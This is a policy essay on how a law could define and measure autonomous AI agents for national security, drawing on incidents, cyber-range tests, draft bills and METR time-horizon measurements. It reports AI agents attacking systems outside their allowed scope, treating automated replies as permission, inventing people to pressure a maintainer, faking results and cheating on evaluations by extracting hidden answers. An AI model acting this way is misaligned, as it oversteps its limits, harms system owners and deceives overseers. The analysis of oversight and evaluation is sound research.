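AISI then looked for similar conduct in a simulation, where no real person could be harmed, and focused on supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they already trust. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra occasionally attacked targets outside them.

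Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as permission, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. This is a problem for any arrangement that lets the agent decide when to consult a person, because asking only helps if a person answers.

One weakness of the simulation, which AISI acknowledges, is that Astra may have behaved differently because it detected signs that the environment wasn't real. OpenAI also reports contrary evidence. In its safety overview of Astra, the company says its alignment evaluations show that the model is less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the software security company Socket, cites a separate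 simulation with 34 serious flags for Astra across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol.

Both results can be right because AISI tested for one kind of misconduct under conditions likely to produce it, while the larger simulation covered a broader mix of work, most of which gives an agent little reason to misbehave. Thirty-four flags in 54,218 tasks is about one in 1,600. That low rate is much less reassuring for a government than for a small firm. A ministry whose agents did 10,000 similar tasks a day would get about six serious flags daily, and some of those could involve passwords or safeguards on live systems.

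Incidents outside these two organisations suggest that the problem is general. The Decoder reported after the Hugging Face attack that METR had already documented 44 cases of agents from major developers acting against their users' intentions, breaking out of test environments or faking results. In September, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and accessed non-public files. Because the portal is a government system, the breach bears directly on national security. These cases do not show how often such incidents occur, because nobody has counted the tasks that agents completed without incident.

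### Deliberate attacks

People have also used agents to attack on purpose. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an operation that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. The group used Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90% of the work, while people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. The agent sometimes exaggerated or made up results, so the attackers had to check them.

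A second espionage case came to light in November 2026. In *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI to steal Tajik government documents, researchers say*, Satter reports that hackers took more than 2,000 documents related to national security from Tajikistan's government. CloudSek, a security company in Singapore, found the evidence on a server that the hackers had accidentally left open. CloudSek said the hackers told an AI agent what to do, and the agent planned the attacks, ran them, kept notes and wrote reports. The agent ran on Hermes, a free framework that anyone can download. Reconnaissance began around mid-August, and the break-in followed about two weeks later. All of this is CloudSek's account, and neither the Kazakh nor the Tajik government had commented when Reuters published the article.

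In both cases the agent saved skilled people a great deal of work. It is harder to show that it let unskilled people do something new. Spies had stolen government documents for decades without AI. Anthropic thought the attackers in its case were working for a state, and CloudSek presented its discovery as a sign that more advanced hackers were now handing work to agents.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has reported much the same pattern, with a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Some of these attacks used software that lets a model plan steps, run ordinary hacking tools and adapt to the results. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the NCSC said the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses and that the tools gave them no abilities beyond those of ordinary criminals. The attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper.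 This supports the claim about speed and scale and counts somewhat against the claim about skill.

The cyberattack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions that November is weaker evidence. Daily Sabah's *Cyberattack on UK's pensions department 'enabled' by AI* quotes Prime Minister Andy Burnham telling a parliamentary committee that "the speed and nature of the activity" indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. The government has not said who was responsible or which tools they used. Speed alone does not prove they used AI, since attackers automated their work long before language models existed.

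The argument that AI agents lower the skill needed for a cyberattack rests mainly on tests. AISI builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which an agent must carry out a whole attack. One, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps across a weakly defended corporate network. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in April 2026, and GPT-5.5 then finished it in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

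By December AISI had a much harder range, Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no planted route in for the agents to find. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve the range.

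AISI gave the agents only an objective, so the person who typed it would not have needed to know how to achieve it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. But an attacker outside the laboratory would also need a way into the target network, a model without its safeguards and a way to avoid the network's human defenders. The range had automated protection but no human defenders, and a setup error gave the models better access to internal systems than AISI had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warning against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

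### The missing comparison

Most of this evidence comes from models whose developers or testers had switched off some of their protections, so it is a poor guide to how often a customer's agent will go wrong. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. ChatGPT's scaffold and system prompt could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. OpenAI ran the test on its own models, so outsiders should want to repeat it. If they get the same result, two equally autonomous agents built on the same model can differ greatly in risk, and a regulator that looked only at their autonomy would miss the difference.

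Missing safeguards are less of an objection when the question is what a deliberate attacker could do. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filters that a company applies to its own service. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so if the gap stays the same, anyone with enough hardware could run a comparable model by early or mid-2027, and its developer could not enforce any safeguards.

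A more basic limitation is that none of these incidents and tests compares an agent with the same model answering questions. GPT-6.2 Astra's success on Zero Energy shows that the agent could get in, but not how much that success depended on autonomy. A person might also have got in by asking Astra for each command and typing it himself.

A fair experiment would have at least three groups attack the same network with the same model. In the first, the agent works alone. In the second, a person steers the agent and can correct it at any point. In the third, people may only ask the model questions in a chat window and must carry out every step themselves. If the third group did nearly as well as the first, the model's knowledge would be the main danger. If only experienced hackers in the third group succeeded, while the agent succeeded no matter who launched it, autonomy would be lowering the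 skill needed to attack.

An attacker who closely supervises an AI agent may be more dangerous than one who leaves it to act alone. AISI notes that a person steering the agent could improve on its results, though it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The NCSC likewise treats the combination of human attackers, models and agent software as the emerging threat. This possibility is a problem for laws that reserve their strictest rules for systems acting without human oversight.

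A rough estimate shows why autonomy matters for scale, even without the experiment. Suppose that a person relaying commands by hand takes ten times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run. One network would then take 154 hours, or about four working weeks. Somebody running agents could attempt a hundred networks in the same month, at a model cost of about $17,000. Defenders would also have more time to notice the slower attacker. The factor of ten is a guess, but it would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion.

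### Dangerous answers

Scale matters much less if one good answer is enough to cause a catastrophe. The usual example is a biological weapon, and the best experiment on this is fairly reassuring about novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic material. Some could use AI models, and the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

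Those percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The group with AI did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, though chance could explain this. The model's explanations don't seem to have made up for a lack of hands-on practice. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which are far weaker than those available now, and no comparable trial has used models from 2026.

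Later findings from developers are more worrying, but they concern well-resourced groups rather than novices. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. This is compatible with the trial, because a state laboratory already has trained staff and equipment. Good advice may save it months, whereas a novice with the same advice would still make mistakes in the lab. But Anthropic was assessing its own product, and an expert judgement about uplift is weaker evidence than a trial.

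In either case a person does the physical work, so taking away the model's tools would not help. Agents could still become more important in biology as more of the work moves onto computers. In October 2026, AISI published research on whether coding agents can rebuild specialised biological AI tools from limited published information. If they can, that would undermine attempts to restrict access to those tools. For now, the ability to give expert advice is a better reason for regulation than the ability to act alone.

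Persuasion is another danger that doesn't need an agent. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in a preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real charitable donations. A foreign intelligence service might use the same ability to recruit an official or persuade an employee to reveal a password.

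A chatbot with no tools can persuade the person using it. This weakens the usual argument for query-only operation, that a person can reject a bad answer, because the person who decides whether to reject it is the target of the persuasion. Autonomy would still let an attacker hold thousands of such conversations at once. The agent in AISI's July incident combined autonomy with persuasion when it invented people to press a maintainer for approval.

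### Which risks depend on autonomy

Unintended break-ins and loss of control are the risks that depend most clearly on autonomy. Human approval is also most useful against these risks, because the person approving the steps wants to prevent the harm. If OpenAI's engineers had seen the agents' plans on 10 July, they would have had good reason to stop the agents.

Capability still matters for these accidents. In AISI's simulation of supply-chain attacks, the rate rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra, although all the models could act on their own. But a rule based only on the model would also be incomplete, because OpenAI's test suggests that a better scaffold and prompt can remove most of the danger.

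Deliberate cyberattacks depend only partly on autonomy, because a competent attacker can also work from a chatbot's answers. As the NCSC has observed, agents make such attacks cheaper and let a small group pursue many targets at once. The same applies to attacks on power and water supplies, many of which would begin with an ordinary network break-in. The NCSC considers it highly likely that AI-powered malware will be used in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028, but none of the incidents above shut down a power station or a waterworks.

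Of the national-security risks, weapons advice and persuasion depend least on autonomy. A government worried about them has to control what models can output and who can receive it, whatever it decides about agents.

Human involvement is a particularly poor sign of safety in cyberattacks, because the decisions people made in the GTG-1002 campaign advanced the attack.

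## How a law could define autonomous operation

Because unintended break-ins and loss of control depend heavily on autonomy, a legislature might want special duties for systems that act alone, even if those duties did little against spies. It would then have to define those systems clearly enough that a company can tell whether the duties apply before it switches a system on, and a court can check afterwards. Most definitions adequately handle a billing agent that releases code overnight. They differ on less clear-cut cases, so it helps to test every definition on the same five.

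### Five test cases

- A chatbot with web search. Someone asks about a change in tax law. The model runs three searches of its own choosing, reads the pages and answers. It can't change anything.
- A coding agent whose user approves everything unread. The billing company's agent holds release credentials and asks before every command. The engineer clicks yes 300 times in half an hour.
- A query service that a customer runs in a loop. The developer sells only text answers. The customer writes a script that runs those answers as commands on a live server all night.
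- A scheduled report writer. Every Monday at six, a program sends the model last week's invoices and puts the model's summary on an internal dashboard. Nobody starts it or checks it.
- Many agents supervised by one person. Two hundred agents repair and release software. Their supervisor watches a screen and can stop any of them, but they never ask her anything.

It seems fairly clear that a national-security law should cover the coding agent, the customer's loop and the 200 agents, but not the chatbot or the report writer. The first three can all damage live systems before anyone has thought about it, while the other two only produce text for people to read. That text could still be dangerous, but a rule about autonomy is the wrong way to regulate it. The law should leave out the chatbot even though a search can carry private data out of a company. Most chatbots can now search the web, and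 a law that covered them all would no longer distinguish agents from other AI systems.

### Involvement, effect, permissions and duration

A law could define autonomy as the lack of human involvement. The FRONTIER Act uses the phrase "no meaningful human oversight or intervention" to describe a harmful act, but the phrase would be much harder to apply as the definition of a system. It doesn't specify whether a chance to refuse counts as meaningful oversight, so either side in court could cite the engineer's 300 unread approvals. Read literally, the phrase also covers the report writer, which nobody oversees.

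A legislature could instead cover any system whose decisions take effect outside the system without a person's approval. It is easier to prove that a system meets this definition, because a log shows whether someone approved. The definition is also easier to get around, because a company only has to add an approval button. The law would exempt the coding agent because the engineer clicked to approve its actions 300 times, but it would cover the report writer because it posts to a dashboard without approval.

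A definition by permissions would cover any system that can make changes outside itself that are hard to undo. It classifies all five cases correctly, but it doesn't really define autonomy. If a second engineer read every command carefully, the law would still treat her agent like the first one. That may be acceptable, as long as legislators realise that they are regulating dangerous access. A more serious problem, which permission tiers share, is that a system may obtain access nobody granted. The definition would have to include whatever access a system could foreseeably obtain, which depends on the model's capability.

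Duration is hard to measure because it is unclear when a period of operation starts, although it sounds more objective than any of these. The report writer works for two minutes a week and may have done so for two years. The 200 agents might each take only 20 minutes over a repair but do about 67 hours of work in total. A limit in hours would also weaken as models got faster, since a model that works ten times as fast can take ten times as many actions before reaching it. Osogami's count of unattended steps avoids this last problem.

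### Five levels named for the user's role

Legislators could also grade autonomy. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang of the University of Washington proposed a well-known five-level scale. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent "is designed to operate without user involvement", and name each level after the role left to the user. They illustrate all five levels with the same model, the same tools and one request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

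| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the research; the agent suggests search terms and summarises on request | The agent acts only when the user calls on it or approves |
| 2 | Collaborator | They agree a plan and work on separate parts of it | The user can edit the agent's work or take it over |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks for advice | The user can pause it and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
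| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches a consequential step | The user approves or refuses, and can say beforehand what needs approval |
| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report | The user can read logs and press an emergency off switch |

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as a design choice, separate from its capability. Under this view, a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a weak agent that does simple sums in the background all day has high autonomy. This distinction helps legislators because a law can require a design choice much more easily than it can require a model to be less capable.

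They propose applying the scale through "autonomy certificates". A developer would submit a working agent to an outside body, which could be a government institute, a nonprofit or a company. The developer would include an "autonomy case", which is evidence and argument that the agent never behaves above a stated level. The outside body would run its own private tests and, if satisfied, issue a certificate with the highest level at which the agent may operate. Other developers and other agents could read the certificate before working with that agent.

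Each certificate would apply to one combination of model, prompts and tools in one environment. If the developer added a tool that can alter a database, it would have to renew the certificate, though a minor change could go through a faster review. Installing a stronger model would also require renewal, which fixes a weakness of permission tiers, since they stay the same when the model changes. Renewals could create a lot of paperwork, because a company that adjusts its agent's prompt every week would need 52 a year unless the certifying body exempted most prompt changes.

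The scale has weaknesses as the basis for a legal duty. Feng and colleagues question how much levels 4 and 5 differ. They imagine an agent that can earn money entirely by itself and another that needs one simple approval to do so, and they conclude that the two carry similar risks. They also list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems at level 4, which is the problem with the engineer's 300 clicks. They allow the "user" to be another AI, so an agent could hold a level 4 certificate even if no person ever approved anything. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent did take another's "GO" as authorisation. A statute that used the scale would have to require that the approver be a person.

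### Grading autonomy and permissions separately

The user-role scale says nothing about what an agent can reach. Safin and Balta keep its five levels of autonomy, with some changes, and add five levels of permissions:

1. The model works only with the text that someone gives it.
2. It can also use safe local tools, such as a program that checks a form for missing fields.
3. It can read outside sources but can't alter any record.
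4. It can make outside changes that are cheap to undo, such as saving a draft for a colleague to correct.
5. It can make changes that are costly to undo, such as a payment or a final submission.

Every system then has two grades. The report writer gets 5 for autonomy and 3 for permissions, since Safin and Balta treat posting a briefing on an internal dashboard as read-only access. The coding agent gets 4 for autonomy and 5 for permissions, assuming that a faulty release is hard to reverse. A law could apply its strictest duties only to systems with at least 4 for autonomy and 5 for permissions. That would cover the three dangerous cases and leave out the two harmless ones.

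Safin and Balta wrote for system designers, and a company that wants a low grade could exploit some of their distinctions. The billing company could say that its coding agent belongs at autonomy level 1, because level 1 on the original scale also involves approval before every action. That would move the agent out of the strict corner without any change to its software. The two versions also define the top level differently. Feng and colleagues give the person at level 5 only an off switch, while Safin and Balta say she "monitors and can intervene". The same 200 agents could therefore be at level 5 under one version and below it under the other, depending on what their supervisor can do besides stop them.

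Permission grades can shift too. In "write staging", one of Safin and Balta's tactics, an agent saves its changes as a draft for later approval. This lowers its permission grade from 5 to 4, which is justified if a person looks at the draft. But if a script approves every draft after ten minutes, the grade falls even though the changes still take effect without human review. "Tool fencing" is more dependable because the limit is built into the tool, which rejects forbidden requests whatever the model does. For instance, a release tool could refuse any change to the table of customer accounts.

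One of their worked examples shows how a system's autonomy level changes over its life. A public body used an agent to sort incoming documents and email each one to the right department. It had considered requiring staff to approve every email, but as the sorting became more accurate, the designers left that step out and had the agent refer a document to an expert only when its confidence fell below a set threshold. The agent worked at autonomy level 5 on easy documents and level 4 on hard ones. A law that assigned a single level to the whole system would have to use one of the two, presumably the higher.

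### Whether levels hide a break

Some critics think autonomy shouldn't be graded at all. In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) compare official and industry definitions of agentic AI and name the "levels of autonomy" fallacy as one of four recurring errors. The definitions they criticize include those in the EU AI Act and NIST's risk-management framework, which both use the phrase "varying levels of autonomy". They argue that a chatbot becomes an agent when a programmer puts the model in a loop with tools, and that this is a difference in kind, not a matter of slightly less supervision. A scale based on human presence places a chatbot and an agent with access to live systems on the same continuum, which draws attention away from the tools and permissions that make the agent dangerous.

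They also warn that counting only levels 4 and 5 as agentic would create a safe harbour for level 3 agents that already use tools and run in a loop. This is a fair concern about thresholds in general, although the official definitions they quote don't set numbered thresholds.

The objection holds for the step from a single answer to a loop, which is not a matter of degree. Before the customer wrote his script, the model's text went to a screen, and afterwards it went to a server. But the objection is much weaker once the loop exists, because the amount of human confirmation can vary. If a repair takes the billing agent 40 tool calls, the company can require confirmation of all 40, of the release alone, or of none. That choice changes the chance of catching the mistake that locked out the accounts department, even though the loop stays the same. Osmond and Jego describe autonomy as the absence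 of a human confirmation step between the model's output and the action that follows. Each call either has that step or doesn't, so an agent that makes 40 calls can have anything from none to 40 confirmations. Their own proposed definition of an agentic system includes "minimal human intervention", which is also a matter of degree.

A definition based on the loop alone would also cover too much. A search chatbot has a loop and a tool, because it picks a search, reads the result and picks another. The loop is better used as an entry test. A system without one is not an agent, and for systems that have one, the law can base the strictness of duties on their degree of autonomy.

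Osmond and Jego are more convincing about other official wording. By their account, the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy watchdog, reserves "agentic AI" for a system that coordinates several sub-agents, and a European Commission report on the agentic AI market uses the term in much the same way. A single coding agent with release credentials would not qualify, nor would the 200 agents if nothing coordinated them. The government of New South Wales describes agents as learning over time, but most agents run on a model whose weights no longer change. Their apparent memory is usually stored text that the scaffold puts back into the prompt. A duty to reassess a system whenever it "learns" might therefore never apply, and a real change to the stored text or the tools would go unnoticed.

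Osmond and Jego go too far when they say that an agent's behaviour is "strictly bounded" by its prompt, its permissions and the surrounding code. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope, but went ahead anyway. Osmond and Jego could reply that OpenAI's sandbox had failed. That is true as an engineering explanation, but a legal definition also has to work when the sandbox fails.

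### What carries over from weapons and cars

The US military has had a definition of autonomy for longer than most regulators. The 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can choose targets and attack them without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

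Two features of this definition would work well for software. First, it depends only on the acts that matter, so a missile that steers itself towards a target chosen by an operator isn't autonomous, however sophisticated its steering. Second, it counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can override it. A similar rule would cover the 200 agents regardless of how closely their supervisor was monitoring them.

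The directive is less helpful on other points. Its term "appropriate" is about as vague as "meaningful". A weapon has one critical act, but a law on agents would need to list several, perhaps including releasing software, moving money, creating accounts and using someone's password. The directive also excludes cyberspace capabilities, so it wouldn't cover a military agent that breaks into foreign networks. Its wording may also change. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum signed that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its main policy on autonomous weapons.

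The usual reference for cars is a scale of levels from 0 to 5 published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. At levels 1 and 2, the car helps with steering or speed, and the driver must watch the road throughout. At level 3, the car does all the driving in certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when the car signals. At level 4, it can bring itself to a safe stop without help, though still only in certain conditions, and at level 5 it can drive anywhere a person could.

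This scale shows that a system of levels can include a structural break, because responsibility for watching the road passes from the driver to the car between levels 2 and 3. A driver who falls asleep in a level 2 car is still responsible for watching the road, since her inattention doesn't change the car's level. By the same reasoning, the engineer who approved 300 commands without reading them would remain responsible for them. This determines who is to blame, but it doesn't place any stricter duties on the agent.

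SAE's most useful concept to borrow is the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to work by itself. A car might drive itself only on motorways in dry weather. An agent's certificate could similarly allow it only to release changes to the invoice page between nine and five. SAE levels have a weakness, though, because they are assigned according to what the manufacturer designed the car to do rather than measured. Nobody designed the customer's loop to meet a level, and the developer of the query service would truthfully say that it sells only answers.

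### Two national-security drafts

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), an American national-security bill, includes autonomy in its definition of "artificial superintelligence". To meet the definition, an AI must be able to let software work "autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time" towards broad goals in open-ended settings. It must also match or exceed people at most mental tasks, and be potentially able to modify itself in ways that could escape human control. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill as S. 2938 on 29 September 2025. It would require developers of advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them, with fines of at least $1 million a day for those who didn't.

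The bill covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whether or not they meet its definition of superintelligence. The definition only guides what the department studies and recommends to Congress. It would also be a poor test for agents, because its autonomy clause describes a capability of the model and includes AI that "can easily be modified" to have it. Anybody could take the model out of a chatbot and put it in a loop, so if the same model runs in all five cases, the answer must be the same for each.

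The bill also defines a "loss-of-control scenario", a term that the FRONTIER Act leaves undefined. The definition includes any case in which a system deviates from its operators' rules or acts beyond the scope they intended. This covers the Hugging Face attack, but also a billing agent that cleans up a file without being asked. The department would have to collect data on how likely both are, and the trivial cases would far outnumber the serious ones.

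As of June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a page on a bill-tracking site, showed no action on the bill since its referral to the Senate commerce committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

Representative Bob Latta's draft, an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has a narrower purpose. Antitrust law can make it risky for rival companies to cooperate, but the amendment would let them share information about certain AI security risks. They could also agree to delay training or releasing a model if they first notified the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission. Two of the risks concern autonomy. One is that AI could "autonomously improve", or help other AI to do so, in a way that creates a reasonable risk of the other listed dangers, such as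 weapons or damage to infrastructure. The other is that AI could substantially reduce people's ability to oversee it. Both apply during development, training and testing as well as after release, so they include internal use.

The clause on oversight is better drafted. Instead of relying on the word "meaningful", it lists specific powers, including the power to monitor an AI system, contain it, restrict its access, disable it and terminate it. Someone could check each of these separately. If each of the 200 agents acts every ten seconds, the supervisor faces 20 actions a second. She can still terminate any agent, but she has lost most of her ability to monitor them. The clause also requires that the AI caused this loss, which is less clear because her employer chose to run 200 agents.

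"Autonomously improve" is harder to apply because the amendment doesn't define it. If a model proposes every change to its successor's training and a tired engineer approves them all, the case is similar to the coding agent's, but with much more at stake. The vagueness matters less here than it would in a rule that imposed duties. A company that relied on the exemption in court would have to prove that it acted in good faith, so it would have reason to stay well within the definition.

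Latta proposed the text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The House Rules Committee's rule for the debate allowed only the amendments it listed, so submitting the text did not put it before the House. Members of both chambers introduced separate bills on the same subject on 23 July 2026. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) says the House bill is meant to establish how antitrust law applies to sharing information about frontier-model risks, and lists five Republican and four Democratic cosponsors. The Senate version had one cosponsor, a Republican, and AIP lists no action on either bill beyond its introduction.

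Another proposed *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, from Representative Valerie Foushee, would have the Secretary of Defense review the risks of the department's own advanced AI, including those "related to varying levels of autonomy". That wording is adequate for commissioning a study, but like the EU's phrase, it doesn't make clear which systems it covers.

### The definitions side by side

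The table applies each definition to the five cases. The top row shows the answers a national-security law should produce, based on the reasoning above. In the rows for weapons and cars, releasing software or running commands on a live server counts as the critical act.

| Definition | Search chatbot | Unread approvals | Customer's loop | Report writer | 200 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Answer wanted* | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
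| No meaningful human oversight | No | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Takes effect without approval | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can make changes that are costly to undo | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Runs unattended for a long time | No | No | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |
| User's role, levels 1 to 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Autonomy and permissions, graded separately | 1 and 3 | 4 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 3 | 5 and 5 |
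| Loop with tools | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weapons directive, adapted | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| SAE driving levels, adapted | Support only | 2 | None assigned | 4 | 4, if they can stop safely |
| S. 2938, autonomy clause | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |
| Latta amendment, oversight clause | No | Disputed | Disputed | No | Disputed |

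No cut-off on the user-role scale covers the coding agent while exempting the harmless report writer, because the report writer sits one level higher. The biggest problem overall is that the coding agent's user approves its actions without reading them. Any definition that depends on what the user does either exempts the agent or leads to disputes about how closely she was paying attention. The permissions test avoids this problem, and so does the strictest category of the two-grade scheme, provided nobody reclassifies the coding agent as level 1.

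A legislature could therefore look first at what a system is permitted to do, and then at whether it acts autonomously. The law would cover any system that runs in a loop and can take an action on a short list, and would presume that the system acts autonomously. The list would contain hard-to-undo actions on live systems or other people's property. An operator could qualify for lighter duties by proving that a person decides on each of those actions, with enough time and information to refuse. The careful engineer's employer could probably prove this. The billing company would have to explain how an average of six seconds was enough for each of its 300 approvals.

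## How a regulator could measure autonomous operation

A rule for autonomous systems would work only if a regulator could check what a company says about its system. The regulator could measure what the model could do unsupervised, what the company has given the system access to, or how people use it. A developer or an agency can test what the model can do before release, but can learn a system's permissions and use only after a customer has set it up.

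### Time horizons

The best-known measure of what a model can do alone is METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and times them on self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the geometric mean of the successful attempts becomes the task's length. METR then gives the model tools and a scaffold and runs it six times on each task. Finally, it fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success, p, from the length of the task:

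p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β is how steeply the system's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The system has a 50% chance of completing a task of length h. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance.

The term "time horizon" is easy to misread, because a model with a ten-hour horizon can't necessarily work unattended for ten hours. METR says that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 15.4 hours that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took on AISI's Zero Energy range is a running time, which is a different quantity from a time horizon. METR also counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

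### A 24-hour threshold

Suppose a law imposed extra duties on any model with a 50% horizon above 24 hours. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face attack, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated on the same scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Sol's measured horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts.

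| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Status under a 24-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Exempt |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Covered |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Covered |

The law would also have to assign the burden of proof. If the agency had to show that the whole interval was above 24 hours, it would fail whether the cheating attempts were discarded or counted as failures. So would the developer if it had to show that the whole interval was below 24 hours.

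METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models. A researcher can sensibly make that judgement, but a company facing fines would challenge it in court.

The right scoring rule depends on the purpose of the law. Someone who wants to know whether Sol can do a week of honest programming should count cheating as failure. A national-security agency has less reason to count it that way, because a model that finds hidden files and exploits the test software has demonstrated some of the skills the agency is worried about. Under METR's standard method, a model that cheats more gets a lower score, which might exempt its developer from the law. But if the agency counted every cheat as a success, a badly built test could make a mediocre model look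 highly capable. The agency would do better to report the cheating rate separately and set separate consequences for it. It would also have to standardise the instructions, since METR believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often models cheat.

The required success rate matters just as much. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the measure's designers, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes. On the same set of tasks, which METR has since replaced, the model's 80% horizon was 27 minutes. A law with a two-hour threshold would cover Opus 4.5 if it used the 50% rate but not if it used the 80% rate.

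The two figures imply a β of about 0.58, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. Opus 4.5 would then have roughly a 28% chance of completing a 24-hour task, and its 25% horizon would be about 32 hours. The 24-hour law would cover the model if the required success rate were 25%, and exempt it by a wide margin if the rate were 50%. The same curve gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. These extrapolations are too uncertain for legal use. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

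A bank that wants an agent to run its payroll needs a success rate close to 99%. An attacker who can keep trying may need only 28%, because four independent attempts at that rate have about a 73% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not fully independent, however. METR looked at a GPT-5 agent on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the agent's 50% horizon. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only tasks where trying again helps.

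### Too few long tasks

In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The invented threshold is well above that. Long tasks are expensive to add because someone has to time people doing them. Timing three professionals on each of 30 tasks that take 24 hours would use 2,160 hours, more than a year of one person's work. METR already relies on experts' time estimates for some tasks.

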